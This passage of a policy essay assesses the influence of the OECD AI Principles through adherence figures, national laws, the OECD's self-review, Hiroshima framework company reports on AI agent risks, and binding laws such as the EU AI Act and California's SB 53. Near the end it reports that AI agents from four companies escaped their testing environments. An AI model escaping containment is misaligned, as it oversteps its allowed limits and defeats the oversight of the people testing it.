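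Newman and The Batch differed in tone, but both made the value of the principles depend on what governments did next. Newman noted that each country still had to build them into its own policies. If even a few of the most powerful OECD countries did so, she wrote, they might have enough influence over multinational companies to set a standard for the whole world.

Three months earlier, speakers had been more critical of soft law at a conference in Helsinki, held on 26 and 27 February 2019 by the Council of Europe and Finland, which then chaired its committee of ministers. According to the Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), those who raised soft law and ethics were "highly sceptical" of relying on them in place of binding law, though many accepted them as a complement. David Kaye, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, said that codes of ethics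 might be "an important complement to, but not a substitute for" binding human rights commitments. Several people cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of Facebook users, as evidence that the public learns of such problems late and that regulators need real powers. Finland's justice minister, Antti Häkkänen, however, preferred to rely on existing law, self-regulation and ethical guidelines, with legislators ready to step in if new needs arose.

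The speakers in Helsinki were not judging the OECD's text. The OECD's committee approved the draft Recommendation only on 14 and 15 March, and the conference programme lists no OECD speaker. The Council of Europe also had an interest in the answer, since it specialises in binding conventions. Even so, the conference's conclusions call for effective remedies wherever someone alleges a human rights violation, and this exposes a gap in the OECD principles, which let people challenge a harmful outcome but specify no remedy.

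### Who has signed up

Newman expected the G20 to refer to the principles at its next summit, and within weeks its leaders had welcomed a version based on them. This brought the wording to large countries outside the OECD, including China, but welcoming it did not make G20 members Adherents (governments that have signed up to the Recommendation itself).

The number of Adherents has grown slowly, by six governments in six years. There were 42 in May 2019 and 46 by July 2021, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*. There were still 46 in December 2023. In June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* reported that Saudi Arabia was one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD. Together with the 38 members, that makes 48. If the principles are a global reference point, that is mainly because other governments and organisations have borrowed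 from them.

Saudi Arabia also fits awkwardly with the idea that the signatories share democratic values. It is an absolute monarchy that has endorsed a text under which AI actors should respect democratic values throughout a system's life, so signing evidently doesn't require a government to meet that standard itself.

### Where the wording has spread

Newman's prediction that other policymakers would use the text has held up better. The OECD listed many examples in its April 2024 implementation report. The British and Israeli governments wrote AI principles that reflect the OECD's. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the OECD principles for their national strategies, Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico used them in recommendations on personal data. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both took their definitions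 of an AI system from the OECD's revised one, although the EU's wording is not identical.

Newman also thought American officials would use the Recommendation "quite quickly", and named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was then planning technical standards for AI. The agency did use the OECD's work in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. But the OECD cites the agency's use of the OECD's 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems, a more practical tool than the principles.

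The OECD also revised its own definition of an AI system in 2023, replacing "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to match other international processes. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time.

A shared definition determines only which systems a law covers. EU legislators set the AI Act's duties for the hiring model, such as documentation and human oversight, and could have written the same duties using a different definition.

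### The OECD's review of its own text

The implementation report is the fullest official assessment of the Recommendation, but the bodies responsible for the Recommendation, the digital policy committee and its working party on AI governance, prepared it themselves. They relied largely on self-reported entries in the policy database and on a questionnaire from December 2023.

National AI strategies were rare in 2017, but by January 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents had one. Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of the 1,020 initiatives in the database, or about 18 each, compared with about seven for each of the other jurisdictions. However, most Adherents are rich countries and would probably have had more AI programmes even without the principles.

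The OECD describes more than 1,000 government AI initiatives on its website as following its principles. This overstates the principles' influence, since governments report their AI policies whatever prompted them, and some, such as France's research programme, are older than the Recommendation.

The questionnaire is weaker evidence. The OECD does not give the total number of replies. Seventeen respondents answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, but only seven answered the matching question about risks. The OECD reported that "most Adherents" saw threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks, though a majority of seven could be as few as four.

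Most of the Adherents that replied reported benefits from signing up, such as guidance for their own policies and closer alignment with other countries. Their complaints are more informative, because officials had little reason to exaggerate them in a report to their own ministers. The main complaint was that the principles were too general to turn easily into practical measures, which is similar to The Batch's second objection. Some governments also lacked technical knowledge or money. Several wanted the OECD to help turn the principles into technical standards and certification.

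Several respondents also thought the principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks and that governments would need other measures, such as regulation. After nearly five years of working with the text, they had reached much the same position as the speakers in Helsinki.

Nearly all the evidence of success is in strategies, guidelines, laws and database entries. These show that governments adopted the OECD's words and, in many cases, spent money on AI, but not that companies or public bodies changed how they build or use it. For hiring software, for example, finding that out would mean checking whether rejected applicants now receive usable explanations and whether employers correct the errors that applicants point out. The OECD acknowledged a similar gap when it found that efforts to monitor AI's effect on the labour market were still limited.

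The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) launched in February, may provide better comparisons between countries. It combines existing and new indicators to measure national AI capabilities and progress on the Recommendation. Because it measures both, a country could presumably improve its result by building data centres without making any AI system more trustworthy. The index also focuses on the five recommendations to governments, so it is unlikely to reveal much about the five values-based principles.

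### What companies report

The Hiroshima reporting framework comes closer to showing how companies behave, because they use it to report what they do. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies apply its voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* reports that twenty organisations from ten countries took part in a trial between July and September 2024.

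Participation has grown since then but remains small. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, count 25 published reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026. The second group used a new version of the framework, launched in late May, which combines tick-box answers with written descriptions to make companies easier to compare. The OECD also designed it to attract smaller firms and a wider range of businesses, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that more developers of the most advanced models are reporting.

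The new reports include questions about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks that agents create. Only eight described assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems the model can reach. This wider check matters because the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than without it.

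These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. Companies that volunteer to report are likely to be more careful than those that don't, and the figures rest on their own descriptions of their practices. Even so, six of the 26 volunteers, knowing their answers would be public, reported no specific way of identifying the risks of their agents. Nobody could have learned this from the 2019 principles or the database of government policies, so the framework improves on both.

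Some businesses like the framework for a different reason. Paula Goldman, who oversees the ethical use of technology at the software company Salesforce, argued in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026; HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process) that conflicting national rules are a primary obstacle to responsible adoption of AI. She wants governments to take an active part in shaping AI, but with a common framework and language. Her title echoes the hope in the 2019 preamble that trustworthiness would help companies compete. Salesforce was among the first to submit a report and contributed to the second version of the framework. It sells software in many countries, so it has an obvious interest in a single set of questions. Her article is good evidence of what large companies want from the OECD, but weaker evidence that customers reward companies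 that report.

### Binding laws

Meanwhile, legislators have passed laws that companies cannot opt out of. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists several of the main developments of 2024, including the EU's completion of the AI Act, the endorsement of the Council of Europe's convention by 41 countries, and wider efforts to implement the OECD principles. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and provides for large fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The largest of them must publish their safety frameworks. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns.

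The definitions in these laws are the best evidence that soft law influenced binding law. SB 53 describes an AI model as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives", which is very close to the OECD's 2023 wording. A developer that must comply in both Europe and California can at least start from similar definitions of AI, although the two laws regulate different sets of systems.

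It is much less clear that the principles caused anyone to legislate. The European Commission's expert group had published its own guidelines a month before the OECD's text, and the incoming Commission had announced an AI initiative by November 2019. The EU would very likely have passed an AI law without the OECD, though with a somewhat different definition of AI.

Legislators added measures including bans, penalties and compulsory incident reports, which is evidence that soft law was not enough. SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to publish some of the same kinds of information that they can volunteer under the Hiroshima framework. This counts against Tominaga's apparent hope in 2017 that guidelines could replace regulation, but much less against Perset's view that a non-binding text could be a step towards it.

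The OECD's 2026 blog posts mostly present voluntary and binding rules as working together. *Bridging frameworks*, for example, compares the Hiroshima framework with the EU's rules and presents them as complementary. But one of the original reasons for choosing a general text, which the OECD stressed in 2019, has been challenged: that future uses of AI were hard to foresee. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, start from a similar difficulty and argue that governments should not wait for it to be resolved.

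Their article appeared on the OECD's blog on 4 December 2026, with a notice that the views are their own. It followed incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped their testing environments. All four companies are based in the United States, which signed the principles in 2019, but the incidents are poor evidence of the principles' effect because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the principles. Régis and her colleagues point out that such risks are hard to estimate, because there is little historical evidence and systems don't always behave in use as they did in tests. They recommend a guide in which three researchers, supported by the Montreal institute Mila, advise governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep policies easy to change. A government could do some of this through voluntary standards,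 but it would need legal powers to limit the spread of harm from a company that refuses to co-operate.
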